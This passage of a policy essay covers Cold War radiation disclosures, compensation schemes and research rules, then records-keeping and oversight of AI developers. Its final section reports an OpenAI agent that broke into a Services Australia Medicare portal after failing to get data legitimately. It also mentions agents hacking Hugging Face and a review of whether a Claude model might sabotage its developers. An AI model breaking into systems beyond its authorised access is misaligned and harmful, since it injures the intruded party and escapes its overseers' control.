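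For the final report, the researchers ran analyses that allowed for uncertain doses and also compared people simply by where they had lived and how much milk they had drunk. They still found no increase. This answers much of the criticism, because a strong effect should have appeared in at least one of the comparisons. Hoffman and four colleagues nevertheless published an "alternative view" in the Health Physics Society's journal in 2007.

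The researchers' assumptions implied about 34 thyroid cancers, 19 that would have occurred anyway and 15 from the iodine. They found 20, and had dose estimates for only 14 of those people. That seems to count against an effect as large as they had assumed, although nobody knew exactly how many cancers such a thorough search would find in an unexposed group. The Advisory Committee had expected far fewer extra cases, about 1.6 among 3,200 people exposed to the early Hanford releases. With 19 cases expected anyway, random variation would often change the count by four or five, so a study of this size had almost no chance of detecting one or two extra cases.

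The null result also does not show that iodine-131 is harmless. Thyroid cancer rose sharply among children exposed after the Chernobyl accident, who received higher doses within weeks. The most comparable study, of children exposed to Nevada fallout in and around Utah, found more thyroid growths overall but no clear increase in cancer alone.

The Advisory Committee had doubted in 1995 that people like Tom Bailie would believe any federally funded study, however well it was done. Bailie had told the committee about a "death mile" where every family had thyroid problems, cancer or handicapped children. If the study was right that Hanford caused few or none of these illnesses, decades of secrecy had made it much harder for Bailie's neighbours to accept a fairly reassuring finding.

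### Iodine from the Nevada tests

In 1997 the National Cancer Institute published reconstructed doses of iodine-131 from about 90 bomb tests in Nevada, mostly in the 1950s, for people in every county of the mainland United States. Its scientists traced the iodine through rain, pasture and milk. The tests had released about 150 million curies, roughly 200 times Hanford's total, but the fallout spread so widely that the average thyroid dose among some 160 million people was only about 2 rad. Young children received several times more.

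The institute estimated that the fallout would eventually cause between 11,300 and 212,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer, with a central figure of 49,000, or one case for every 3,300 people. No doctor could notice such an increase, yet the total is far greater than anything expected at Hanford. The range is wide partly because of the same doubts about milk and partly because scientists knew less about the risk from iodine-131 than about the risk from X-rays.

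The estimate was a late review of the hazard, and its publication was also delayed. Congress had asked for it in a 1982 law. Senate critics complained in 1998 that the institute had had most of the results since the early 1990s and had let work on the report lag. By 1997, people who had been children in the years of heaviest fallout were in their forties, and some had presumably already had thyroid cancer without hearing of a possible cause.

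Prompt publication may not have saved many lives. A National Academies committee advised in 1999 against screening the whole population, because screening would lead to many needless operations and the cancer is usually curable. The committee also thought the county figures were too uncertain to estimate an individual's dose. But people could have told a doctor about their childhood exposure, and the institute should not have decided for them, by delaying publication, that the information was of no use.

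### The probability of causation

A person with cancer who seeks compensation needs an answer about one case, and neither a medical examination nor a study of thousands of people can give one. Officials instead calculate the probability of causation. It depends on the excess relative risk (ERR), the fractional increase in cancer risk that a dose produces:

probability of causation = ERR / (1 + ERR)

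Suppose a dose raises the risk of cancer by half, so that ERR is 0.5. In a group of people with this dose, there are 50 extra cancers for every 100 that would have occurred anyway. The radiation accounts for 50 of the 150 cancers, or a third (0.5/1.5). When ERR reaches 1, the probability that radiation caused a given cancer is 50 percent, the usual threshold for payment.

The result describes the whole group, even when it is applied to one member, so it can't show which 50 people would have stayed well without the radiation. Radiation may also bring forward a cancer that would have developed later anyway, and the formula doesn't count this harm properly.

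The federal programs that compensate nuclear weapons workers and veterans estimate the probability that radiation caused a claimant's cancer. They use the 99th percentile of that estimate, which the true probability has only a 1 percent chance of exceeding, rather than the central value, and check whether it reaches 50 percent.

Leukaemia in nuclear workers gives a useful example. *Updated findings on temporal variation in radiation-effects on cancer mortality* reports results from INWORKS, a study of workers in France, Britain and the United States. The ERR for death from most kinds of leukaemia was 2.68 per gray, with a 90 percent range of 1.13 to 4.55. The top of that range is the 95th percentile. If the uncertainty above the central figure follows a lognormal curve, the 99th percentile is about 5.7 per gray. For a worker whose bone marrow received 0.2 gray, or 20 rad, the results are:

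| Estimate of the risk | ERR at 0.2 gray | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|
| Central | 0.54 | 35% |
| 95th percentile | 0.91 | 48% |
| 99th percentile | 1.13 | 53% |

The worker would be paid only under the 99th percentile rule. On the central estimate, a claimant would need 0.37 gray to reach 50 percent, about twice the 0.18 gray needed at the 99th percentile. The real schemes also adjust for factors such as age and time since exposure.

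Under this rule, uncertainty about the dose helps the claimant as well. If a second worker has a reliable badge reading of exactly 0.1 gray, the probability at the 99th percentile is 36 percent, and the claim fails. If the badge records are lost, an analyst might estimate the same 0.1 gray, but with a two in three chance that the true dose was between half and twice that. Combining this with the uncertainty about the risk raises the 99th percentile to about 61 percent, and the claim succeeds. Under such a rule, the government will pay many people who were not harmed by radiation. The justification is that the government was responsible for the records, so it should bear most of the cost of not having them.

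### When the doses themselves are too low

The generous percentile helps only if the analysts describe their uncertainty honestly. In 2003 a National Academies committee, again under Till, found that a Defense Department contractor had often failed to do this when calculating doses for veterans who had attended American bomb tests or occupied Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Its analysts had greatly underestimated the radioactive material that some men breathed in and had ignored what those men swallowed. Some calculations were illegible, quality control was poor, and nobody independent oversaw the programme.

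One mistake the analysts made was to neglect old fallout at the Nevada site. The blast wave from a new explosion could lift dust that earlier tests had contaminated, and troops in forward positions would then breathe it. The analysts had also denied some veterans the benefit of the doubt about where they had been and what they had done, although the programme's rules required it. If an analyst leaves out a route of exposure, the supposed upper limit can be below the true dose, and taking a high percentile of the risk may not make up for the omission.

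### Newer estimates of the risk

Scientists have also kept revising the risk per unit of dose, and the choice of study can matter as much as the choice of percentile. INWORKS found an ERR of 0.52 per gray for all solid cancers together. *Radiation Exposure and Cancer Mortality*, a recent study of people living near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, cites earlier work there that found 1.77 per sievert. For gamma rays, grays and sieverts are equivalent. On the central estimates, a claimant with a solid cancer would need 1.9 grays to reach 50 percent using the first figure and less than 0.6 sievert using the second. One reason to prefer the workers' figure is that most of the workers wore badges, while the Kazakh doses are reconstructions.

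The Million Person Study, which is to cover about a million American workers and veterans exposed to low dose rates, should eventually narrow the range. It includes Hanford's workers, but not the children across the river who drank the milk. *US Million Person Study on low dose rate exposures to radiation* (2026), an article by the British radiation consultant Ian Fairlie reposted by nuclear-news, summarises the early findings. Among roughly 600,000 people, the researchers found a risk of leukaemia, some evidence of more solid cancers, and only a low risk of lung cancer. They also found chromosome damage in veterans 65 years after exposure to fallout, and a link with Parkinson's disease. The study had not yet produced overall risk estimates that a compensation scheme could use in the formula.

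## Compensation, cleanup and new rules

The government's first payments after the Advisory Committee's report went to the families of the plutonium patients. It paid them because officials had hidden the injections from them, and dose estimates played no part. Many claims by weapons workers and veterans, however, depend on dose estimates.

### What experimental subjects received

ACHRE's recommendations of October 1995 mainly concerned people who had taken part in research that could not help them. The committee recommended a personal apology and money for subjects who had lost their chance to seek justice because officials kept an experiment secret to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits, and for anyone an experiment had physically injured. Subjects whom researchers had used without proper consent, but had not injured, would get only a personal apology.

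The committee found three groups that met the secrecy test: the 18 plutonium patients, a patient known only as Cal-Z whom doctors had injected with zirconium, and people who received whole-body radiation in wartime research. *Righting Past Wrongs*, a chapter of the Clinton administration's 1997 response, counts 52 people in the last two groups, none of them identified. The total of 70 is more than twice the 30 or so that the American Institute of Physics had reported. By then the government had settled with the families of 16 plutonium patients, every family that had come forward. All 18 patients had died before they could be paid. In a settlement announced in November 1996, 12 families of people injected with plutonium or uranium shared $4.8 million.

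People with injuries had a harder time getting compensation. The committee named several experiments that might qualify, including the uranium injections and the irradiation of prisoners, but left the courts or a future review panel to decide who had been injured. The administration created no panel and told people to claim damages from the government under an existing law, the Federal Tort Claims Act.

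Some families did better by suing the institutions that had done the research. Between 1960 and 1971, doctors at the University of Cincinnati, funded by the Defense Department, gave about 90 cancer patients whole-body or partial-body radiation. In 1995 a federal judge refused to dismiss the families' lawsuit, and the two sides settled in 1999 for about $5 million and a memorial plaque. That comes to a little over $50,000 a patient before legal costs, compared with $400,000 for each family in the 1996 settlement. The boys at the Fernald school, for whom the committee had recommended only an apology, later shared $1.85 million from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Quaker Oats.

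Most subjects got only the general apology that President Clinton gave when he received the report on 3 October 1995. The administration decided this was enough, although the committee had asked for individual apologies wherever the evidence of a wrong was clear. Some subjects may not have heard Clinton's apology, because the verdict in the O. J. Simpson murder trial dominated the news that day.

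Few subjects would have heard from the government in any other way. Under the committee's guidelines, officials needed to seek out a subject only if the experiment had added at least 1 in 1,000 to the person's remaining risk of dying of cancer and more than 10 percent to the risk for the organ concerned, and if early treatment would do more good than harm. The normal risk of dying of cancer is about 220 in 1,000, and the committee admitted that its threshold was arbitrary. It found nobody who met all the criteria. Even the children in the riskier iodine experiments would probably not meet them, since their expected 2.6 extra thyroid cancers per 1,000 children would cause at most about 0.26 deaths.

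The administration agreed to notify some others, including anyone who asked. By December 1996 the DOE had answered more than 20,000 requests for information and researched 3,000 cases. The Department of Health and Human Services, which had sponsored more research on people than any other agency, had answered about 90 inquiries. At a workshop that February, many former subjects and relatives wanted the government to find everyone it had wronged and to pay for care from doctors of their choice. They did not trust officials to decide who needed to know. Officials replied, correctly, that they did not have the subjects' names for most experiments, which was partly the agencies' fault.

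### Why payment depended on secrecy

The committee supported paying compensation for secrecy even though it could not tell whether the plutonium had harmed anybody. It reasoned that officials had taken something valuable from the patients, because people who don't know about an injection can't complain about it. The government did not tell some patients about their injections until 1974. The papers that revealed the officials' motives stayed secret for another 20 years, until the committee's staff retrieved them. The committee also argued that a cover-up wrongs the whole public, which relies on officials to obey the law, and that this justified paying the patients' children.

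One objection is that the rule treated similar people differently. The committee would have paid the families of the Rochester uranium patients only if someone proved an injury, but the families of plutonium patients needed no such proof.

The rule also depended on whether officials had put their motives in writing. The committee could prove the motive for hiding the plutonium injections because a memorandum survived in which an AEC officer warned of a "devastating lawsuit." If another agency had hidden an experiment for the same reason but written nothing down, or had burned the file, the subjects would have had no claim on this ground. The committee could have presumed a bad motive wherever an agency had concealed such an experiment and could not produce its records. It made a comparable presumption for injured subjects, who did not have to prove that researchers had failed to get their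 consent.

### The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act

Congress had already set up a much larger scheme in 1990. Under the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, claimants need a listed disease and proof that they were in a listed place or job at the right time. Downwinders, the people who lived downwind of the Nevada tests, do not have to show what dose they received or that fallout caused their cancer. The scheme at first paid downwinders $50,000, test participants $75,000, and uranium miners $100,000.

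To qualify for compensation, a non-smoking miner with lung cancer originally had to show 200 "working level months" of exposure to the decay products of radon, and a smoker 300 to 500. (A working level month is 170 hours of breathing air at a standard concentration.) Many mines had no accurate measurements, so the Advisory Committee suggested accepting a minimum time underground, such as a year. The administration responded with a complicated bill that would have made partial payments in doubtful cases. Congress chose a simpler approach, cutting the threshold to 40 working level months in 2000. Two years later it accepted one year's work in a mine instead, much as the committee had proposed.

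The law lapsed in June 2024. Congress revived it in July 2025 as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending law. *Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program (RESEP)*, a health programme's guide for claimants, sets out the changes. Downwinders in New Mexico, Idaho, all of Utah, and Mohave County, Arizona, can now claim. The law also covers more kinds of uranium work, up to 1990, and people who lived near bomb-programme waste in parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Alaska and Kentucky. The deadline for claims is 31 December 2027.

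The first nine months of claims under the new law appear in the Justice Department's *Awards to Date 04/14/2026* (2026).

| Group | Usual payment | Claims | Approved | Awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downwinders | $100,000 | 9,757 | 1,218 | $121.8 million |
| Participants at test sites | $100,000 | 99 | 17 | $1.7 million |
| Uranium workers | $100,000 | 757 | 113 | $11.3 million |
| Residents near bomb programme waste | $50,000, or $25,000 to survivors | 13,769 | 1,698 | $80.5 million |

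The department had rejected only one claim, though it turned down about 16 percent of downwinders' claims under the old law. It had probably decided the easiest cases first.

Claims have come in much faster than officials can decide them. In November 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that awards to newly eligible people had passed $1 billion. EconoTimes' *U.S. Radiation Compensation Program Awards Top $1 Billion* (2026) reported more than 67,000 claims and 14,000 approvals, which leaves about 53,000 people waiting. At the average pace since April, the department would need almost three years to reach them all, but the trust fund that pays them expires at the end of 2028. Officials have been speeding up, so they may still finish in time. Sisk (2026) reported in *Bad actors use bogus offers to go after payouts to families* that scammers have begun to target New Mexico families who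 expect a payment.

Awards since 1990 totaled more than $3.3 billion by the end of August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026).

Nobody seems to have counted the people who died before they could claim, but the waste awards allow a partial estimate. If every award up to April was either $50,000 to a living patient or $25,000 to survivors, about 1,520 went to patients and 180, roughly one in ten, went to survivors. That share must understate the deaths, since survivors have less to gain and may not have the medical records. Survivors of downwinders can claim too. Someone who was 20 when the first atomic bomb exploded at the Trinity site in New Mexico would have turned 100 in 2025, the year the law first covered the area.

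### The weapons workers' scheme

The Energy Employees Occupational Illness Compensation Program Act of 2000 created a separate scheme for workers in nuclear weapons plants. It pays $150,000 and medical costs for cancers linked to radiation and for lung disease caused by beryllium, a metal used in weapons. In 2004 Congress added payments of up to $250,000 for illnesses from other toxic substances. By 2023 the scheme had paid out more than $20 billion, several times as much as the older act.

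Most workers with cancer must pass the probability of causation test, but some groups are exempt. A group can join a "special exposure cohort" if government scientists decide that they can't estimate its members' doses accurately enough and that the members' health may have been endangered. A member who worked at the site for 250 days and develops one of 22 cancers receives compensation without a dose estimate. Missing records therefore help these workers, but in Britain, which has no dedicated scheme for its test veterans, they can cause a pension claim to fail.

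Dose estimates helped American veterans less. The Advisory Committee had questioned why the government spent more on calculating doses than on compensating veterans. In 1997 the administration, relying on the dose programme's own estimates, answered that most of the doses were too low to raise the risk of disease significantly, and that independent experts had reviewed the methods. In 2003 the National Academies found that many of the estimates were too low and that the programme had no independent oversight.

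### Records, lawsuits and lobbying

Released records were only one cause of these schemes. In the late 1970s, the government opened many AEC papers on fallout, and people in Utah and neighbouring states used them as evidence in a large lawsuit. In 1984 a federal judge found the government negligent and ruled for ten of the 24 plaintiffs whose cases he had tried. An appeals court threw out the awards in 1987 because the law protects the government from suits over policy decisions, whatever the facts. Uranium miners lost their case for a similar reason. Congress was then the only place where the plaintiffs could still use their strong evidence, and it passed the compensation act in 1990.

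The compensation scheme for workers also followed a lawsuit and press reports. In 1999 employees of the uranium plant at Paducah, Kentucky, alleged that workers there had been exposed to plutonium without being told, and a newspaper investigation brought the claims national attention. The DOE then reversed decades of policy and accepted that work in its plants had made people ill.

Records mattered less in New Mexico, where the fallout from Trinity had been public knowledge for decades and residents had campaigned for some 20 years to be included. In Missouri, a 2023 press investigation drew on old government papers about waste stored near St Louis. Many of the papers had been released under the Freedom of Information Act. Josh Hawley, a Missouri senator, took up the cause and helped get the state included in the 2025 law. When the claims website opened, Hawley said his staff had spent over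 two years seeking justice for the Missourians affected, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Sen. Hawley praises online portal for RECA claims* (2026).

Hanford's neighbours are still excluded from compensation. In 1997 the administration promised to seek compensation for people near weapons plants if studies found extra cancers, and the thyroid study found none. Yet residents near the Missouri waste qualify without having to show extra cancers. Hanford's downwinders had many released documents and a reconstructed dose for every district, but they did not have enough support in Congress.

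### Mercury at Oak Ridge

The Y-12 weapons plant at Oak Ridge is the best example of released records changing how the government handled a hazard that was still present. The plant used mercury in its lithium work, mostly between 1950 and 1963. In 1977 its managers prepared an inventory of the lost mercury and classified it.

The *Appalachian Observer*, a small weekly newspaper nearby, requested the inventory under the Freedom of Information Act. In May 1983 the DOE released a declassified version, which listed 2.4 million pounds of mercury as lost or unaccounted for. Much of this was an accounting gap, since only about 750,000 pounds had escaped. Two House subcommittees held a hearing in Oak Ridge that July.

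Two environmental groups, the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation and the Natural Resources Defense Council, then sued the department over its handling of waste at the plant. The DOE argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted its weapons plants from the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the 1976 law on hazardous waste. In April 1984, in *LEAF v. Hodel*, a federal judge in Tennessee rejected that argument. The waste law applies except where it is inconsistent with the Atomic Energy Act, and the judge saw no inconsistency in regulating ordinary chemical waste. If a plant's secrets needed protection, the president could exempt it. The judge also found that the plant was discharging pollutants into streams without the permits that the Clean Water Act required.

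The DOE did not appeal, and it applied the ruling to its other weapons plants. It kept control of radioactive materials, but state and federal environmental officials could now inspect the plants' chemical waste and demand changes. For nearly 40 years, only the agency that ran the plants had overseen how they disposed of this waste.

The judge had to interpret two statutes and didn't need the mercury inventory to do it. But the hazardous waste law had been in force for years before anybody sued, and disclosing the inventory turned an obscure question about permits into an urgent local one. At the time of the disclosure, the plant was still producing waste and the local creek was still polluted. Four decades later, the cleanup at Y-12 was unfinished.

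### Limits on secret research

Besides compensation, the Advisory Committee wanted safeguards against a repetition. It recommended that no agency do secret research on people without their informed consent, and that subjects be told which agency was funding the research. An independent panel of experts and citizens with security clearances would have to approve each project before it began.

President Clinton accepted most of this in a memorandum of 27 March 1997, published in the Federal Register as *Strengthened Protections for Human Subjects of Classified Research* (1997). He did not create the panel, but the ordinary ethics committee for each project, called an institutional review board, would include a security-cleared member from outside the government. Any member who opposed a project could appeal to the head of the agency and then to the White House science office. The outside member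 would see the evidence before anyone was exposed, which a late reviewer cannot do, but could not publish an objection.

Clinton told agencies to write these changes into the Common Rule, the regulation on human research that most of them share, within a year. After that, no agency was to do secret research on people unless it had made the changes. The agencies never made them. The Federal Register (2017) gives 2005 as the year of the rule's last amendment before the 2017 revision, which also left out the secrecy provisions. Read literally, the memorandum has therefore banned all secret research on people since March 1998. A bill described in *Human Research Subject Protections Act of 2000* would have put some of the limits into law, but Congress did not pass it.

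Agencies adopted parts of the memorandum separately. The FBI set up a review board in 1998, according to The Washington Times (2023). The board for a secret military project must have at least one voting member who is not a federal employee, and dissenters may appeal to the secretary of defense, according to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Department of Defense (DoD) Regulations for Human Research*.

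The DOE took much longer. Its lawyers decided only in 2015 that the 1997 memorandum was still in effect and applied to the department, according to FAS's *New Rules on Classified Human Subject Research at the Dept of Energy* (2016). The department's *Protection of Human Subjects in Classified Research* (2016) then forbade any waiver of consent and required a yearly report to the White House on the number of classified projects and human subjects.

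The current order, the Department of Energy's *Protection of Human Research Subjects* (2026), is a little looser. A review board may waive consent if the project falls into a category that the ordinary regulations exempt, such as some surveys and studies of existing data, though the full board must still review the project. This change is modest, since exempt research that isn't secret often needs no formal consent. The change to appeals could matter more, because the final appeal may now go to the director of national intelligence instead of the science office. Almost all of the department's secret human research is for other federal agencies, so a project's sponsor might belong to the intelligence community that the director leads.

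These rules bind the department's staff and, by contract, its laboratories. But research subjects can't sue to enforce the memorandum the rules are based on, because it expressly creates no legal rights. A later president could also withdraw it.

### Secret releases and destroyed files

The committee got less of what it wanted on deliberate releases of harmful material. It had found that the environmental laws in force in 1995 still allowed an agency to make such a release in secret. It recommended that an independent panel review every planned release that involved secrecy, and that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keep permanent records of its secret reviews and report to Congress.

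The administration refused the panel. *Protecting Future Human Subjects*, another chapter of the 1997 response, argues that secret releases are extremely rare and that a new body would add bureaucracy without necessarily making anybody safer. That rarity is a fair reason not to set up a standing agency, but a panel that met only when somebody proposed a secret release would have cost very little. The EPA promised to keep a permanent file of its secret environmental reviews and to give Congress information on request. This promise was an administrative policy with no new law behind it, and outsiders can't easily check that the EPA has kept it because the reviews are classified.

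The committee had also asked agencies to keep a permanent record of every file they destroyed, because it had often been unable to tell whether missing papers still existed. According to *Openness in Government*, the administration thought this impractical because agencies throw away so many routine papers. It agreed only that agencies would permanently keep records of secret experiments on people. That would preserve the records of another plutonium experiment, if officials recognised it as an experiment, but not the discharge logs needed to reconstruct another release like the Green Run.

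### How much the delay mattered

The time between a hazard and its disclosure is a poor guide to how much the disclosure changed.

| Hazard | When it arose | Main disclosure | Delay | What could still change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe reactor accident | 1965 estimate | 1973 | 8 years | Later licences and renewals of the liability law |
| Mercury at Oak Ridge | 1950–63 | 1983 | 20–33 years | Waste handling at all weapons plants, and the cleanup |
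| Iodine from Hanford | 1944–57 | 1986 | 29–42 years | Health studies and advice to patients |
| Plutonium injections | 1945–47 | 1993, when a newspaper named patients | 46–48 years | Payments to families and rules for new research |

The accident study came out soonest, but Congress had already renewed the liability law for ten years without it. The mercury figures were at least 20 years old but had a greater effect, because the department was still running the plant and a court could order it to change. At Hanford the iodine had decayed within months of each release. By 1986 there was none left to clean up, and the children who had drunk the contaminated milk were in middle age.

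Payment has often come much later than disclosure. Government scientists measured the danger to uranium miners in the 1950s, but Congress did not pass a law to compensate them until 1990, and many could not qualify until it relaxed the conditions ten years later. The families near Trinity waited 80 years, and those who have filed since 2025 are in a queue of more than 50,000 claims.

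## Records of AI development and who can review them

Late review of the Cold War programmes worked only where somebody had created a record, kept it and could be made to hand it over. Reviewers of AI will need the same things. Many of the AEC's papers, including those that General Electric's staff wrote at Hanford, ended up with a government department that the public could petition and Congress could question, but private companies own nearly all the records of how they built and tested today's AI systems.

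### What a reviewer would want to see

Among these records, an internal risk assessment is the closest equivalent to Brookhaven's drafts, and a training log serves much the same purpose as Hanford's discharge log. Model weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour, have no close Cold War equivalent.

| Record | What a later reviewer could learn from it | How it is most likely to go missing |
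|---|---|---|
| Safety test results | What the developers knew a model could do, and when | Nobody writes up the test, or only a summary survives |
| Incident reports | How often models caused harm or nearly did | Nobody notices the incident |
| Internal risk assessments | What managers believed when they went ahead | The company keeps only the published version |
| Training logs | Which data and rewards shaped the model, and what it did in training | Software deletes them to save space |
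| Unredacted safety frameworks | What the company planned to do as its models became more dangerous | The legal retention period ends |
| Model weights | How the model behaves when someone runs it again | The company deletes them after retiring the model, or closes |

### What the laws require companies to keep

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law on these records. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. They must publish a safety framework and, for each new model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, they may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years. Normally every three months, they must also send the state's Office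 of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

The public can't request most of what the state receives. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, the act exempts incident reports, internal-use risk assessments and employee reports from the state's Public Records Act. From 2027 the emergency office will publish a yearly summary of incidents that doesn't identify the companies.

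New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies much of this, including the five-year period. Redactions must be "necessary" to protect things like trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Developers must report a critical safety incident to a new state office within 72 hours of determining that it happened, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York's general public records law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets and information that would damage a company's competitive position if disclosed.

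Illinois built SB 315 on the same template, as the firm explains in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the state also amended its freedom of information law to exempt specified information connected with the act, and gave private citizens no right to sue under the act. SB 315 adds to the template by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this requirement as the first of its kind in the United States.

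The five-year rule covers only information that a company has removed from a document it published. A similar rule would not have obliged the AEC to keep the two drafts of the Brookhaven study, because the AEC published neither. A company today could likewise decide not to finish an awkward report. But California forbids large developers to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. A similar ban might have stopped Palfrey from writing that no new report existed.

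The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets longer periods for keeping records. A company from outside the EU that offers a general-purpose model there must normally appoint a representative, who keeps the model's technical documentation available to officials for ten years. It covers how the developers trained and tested the model. For systems that the act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, the provider must also keep the documentation for ten years, but in most cases has to keep the system's automatic logs for only six months. The European Commission can demand documents on general-purpose models and can test the models itself. Its officials must protect trade secrets, and they can refuse public requests for documents if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests. They can refuse on that ground even after 30 years, the EU's usual limit on withholding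 documents.

### Company papers and the Freedom of Information Act

FOIA applies to federal agencies and does not reach a private company's files. Federal funding for research into a hazard does not by itself give the public access to the evidence. In the Supreme Court case *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), a group of doctors sought the raw data behind a federally funded study that had linked a diabetes drug to deaths from heart disease. They lost because a private research group held the data and the agency that funded the study had never obtained a copy.

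Anyone can request a paper that a company has given to a federal agency, but the exemption for confidential commercial information usually protects it. Lower courts had generally required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Information now qualifies if its owner keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The agency normally warns the company before releasing anything, and the company can sue to prevent the release. Unlike the exemption for internal deliberations, this one does not lapse after 25 years.

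Other laws protect some papers even further. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the Federal Trade Commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October 2026 as part of an expanding investigation of AI safety. The commission can compel a company to produce evidence, but it does not have to release that evidence to people who request it under FOIA. Neither Anthropic's rivals nor safety researchers can therefore use FOIA to read the company's secrets.

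### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced models, has had better access than any of these laws would give it. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on computing, staffing and benchmark scores. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

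METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

Readers can check only part of the argument that AI R&D has accelerated at Anthropic. Its models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR had stronger evidence that it couldn't publish, because their agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut most of the evidence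 METR's staff had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the cuts included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders would need that analysis to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, the company's public report put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent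 with the central estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close that estimate was to two.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the early warning threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Seaborg's two-page letter had also given Congress a conclusion without the numbers, and outsiders had to wait eight years to compare the conclusion with the numbers.

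Unlike the historian Walker, who could study the AEC's decisions only long afterward, METR saw the evidence while Anthropic was still making its decisions. But Walker could publish whatever he found, whereas METR needed the company's permission to show the evidence to anyone else. METR's access also depends on Anthropic's goodwill. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it was giving METR "employee-like access" because some safety information is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. A month earlier, Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing, according to Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

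Reviews also differ in how closely they examine what a company withholds. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers, and summarized what Anthropic had cut from the public version. For another risk report from the same period, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR staff had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence.

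Members of Britain's Parliament have now asked to see the evidence behind the November assessment. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, requested the unredacted report on 27 November, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, acknowledged for the company that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, that commercial secrecy might justify withholding the report from publication, but not from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December. His argument is strong, since Anthropic has already shown the material to one set of outsiders, though the company could reasonably worry that a committee of politicians is more likely to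 leak it.

### OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal

In METR's case, the issue was what outsiders could publish, while the Australian government did not know there was anything to ask for.

Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent was researching medical spending. OpenAI was running it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for the Medicare health scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

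OpenAI's security team found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of the company's test and training runs, and had documented it internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia uses for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there read the email for a day and a half, and the prime minister's office did not hear of it for nine days. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, told the public on 24 September. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026) and said the agent was not believed to have reached personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

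The record existed because OpenAI had logged the agent's activity and kept the log long enough to search it. Hanford's neighbours had no such record of the doses their children received. But only OpenAI could search the log, and it decided when to tell the victim. The government's own papers became public after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them and a minister tabled them in parliament on 23 November, two months after the announcement.

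California's law would probably not have shortened the delay, because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers death, injury or catastrophic risk, and this breach seems to have involved none of them. New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so even if the breach had qualified, the time before August would not have counted. The report would also have gone to New York officials, who would then have had to think to notify the Australian government. In Britain, after OpenAI agents hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had to write to ministers to ask what reporting rules existed (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

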